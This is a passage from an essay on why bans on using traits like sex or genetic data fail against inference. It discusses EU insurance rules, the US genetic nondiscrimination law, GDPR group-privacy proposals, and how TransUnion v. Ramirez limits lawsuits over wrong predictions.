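Banning an input also fails when other inputs reveal the same information. EU insurers have not been allowed to charge men and women different premiums since December 2012. But purchases indicate gender fairly reliably, so an insurer with shopping data could reintroduce the difference in premiums without recording anyone's sex. To detect this, a regulator or the insurer needs to know which customers are women. For the same reason, the AI Act allows makers of high-risk systems to process special-category data to look for bias, under strict conditions.

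If a law bans a particular use of a trait and covers every way of learning that trait, companies can't get around the ban by substituting other data. The American Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers to use genetic information to set premiums, even if the customer consents. The Act counts illnesses among a customer's relatives as genetic information, so it also covers what other people's data reveal about her. Because the insurer can't act on the information, it gains nothing by treating a refusal to disclose it as a sign of higher risk. One drawback is that healthy people pay part of the cost of insuring others. The Act also doesn't apply to life insurance, where the same information can still count against her.

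Some proposals would move the decision from individuals to groups. The GDPR already requires companies to assess the risks before they profile people extensively to make important decisions, and to ask those affected for their views where appropriate. It also lets people authorise non-profit organisations to complain on their behalf. Pam Dixon's abstract for a 2026 privacy scholars' conference (PLSC, 2026) observes that privacy law protects individuals while AI systems can harm groups, and proposes a system for governing collective privacy. The Tech Policy Press essay *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* calls for binding impact assessments and for rules on what a model can infer as well as on the data it holds.

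A patients' association could speak for people with diabetes, but it is harder to see who could speak for customers whose only common feature is that each calls the same few people every evening. They don't know one another, and the group may disappear when the company next retrains its model.

The most serious objection to all of these limits is that they are hard to enforce. Cofone's *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, a June 2026 commentary on data brokers, endorses the argument that rights to opt out and delete fail because the law has given individuals an impossible task, not because people exercise them badly. People harmed by inferred data may also struggle to get help from the courts. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, names the American rules on who may sue as an obstacle.

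In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the US Supreme Court considered the claims of 8,185 people whom the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court held that 1,853 of them could sue over the label because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. It held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because the label had stayed in TransUnion's own files. On that reasoning, a person has little basis to sue in federal court over a wrong prediction that a company keeps to itself, even if she finds out about it.
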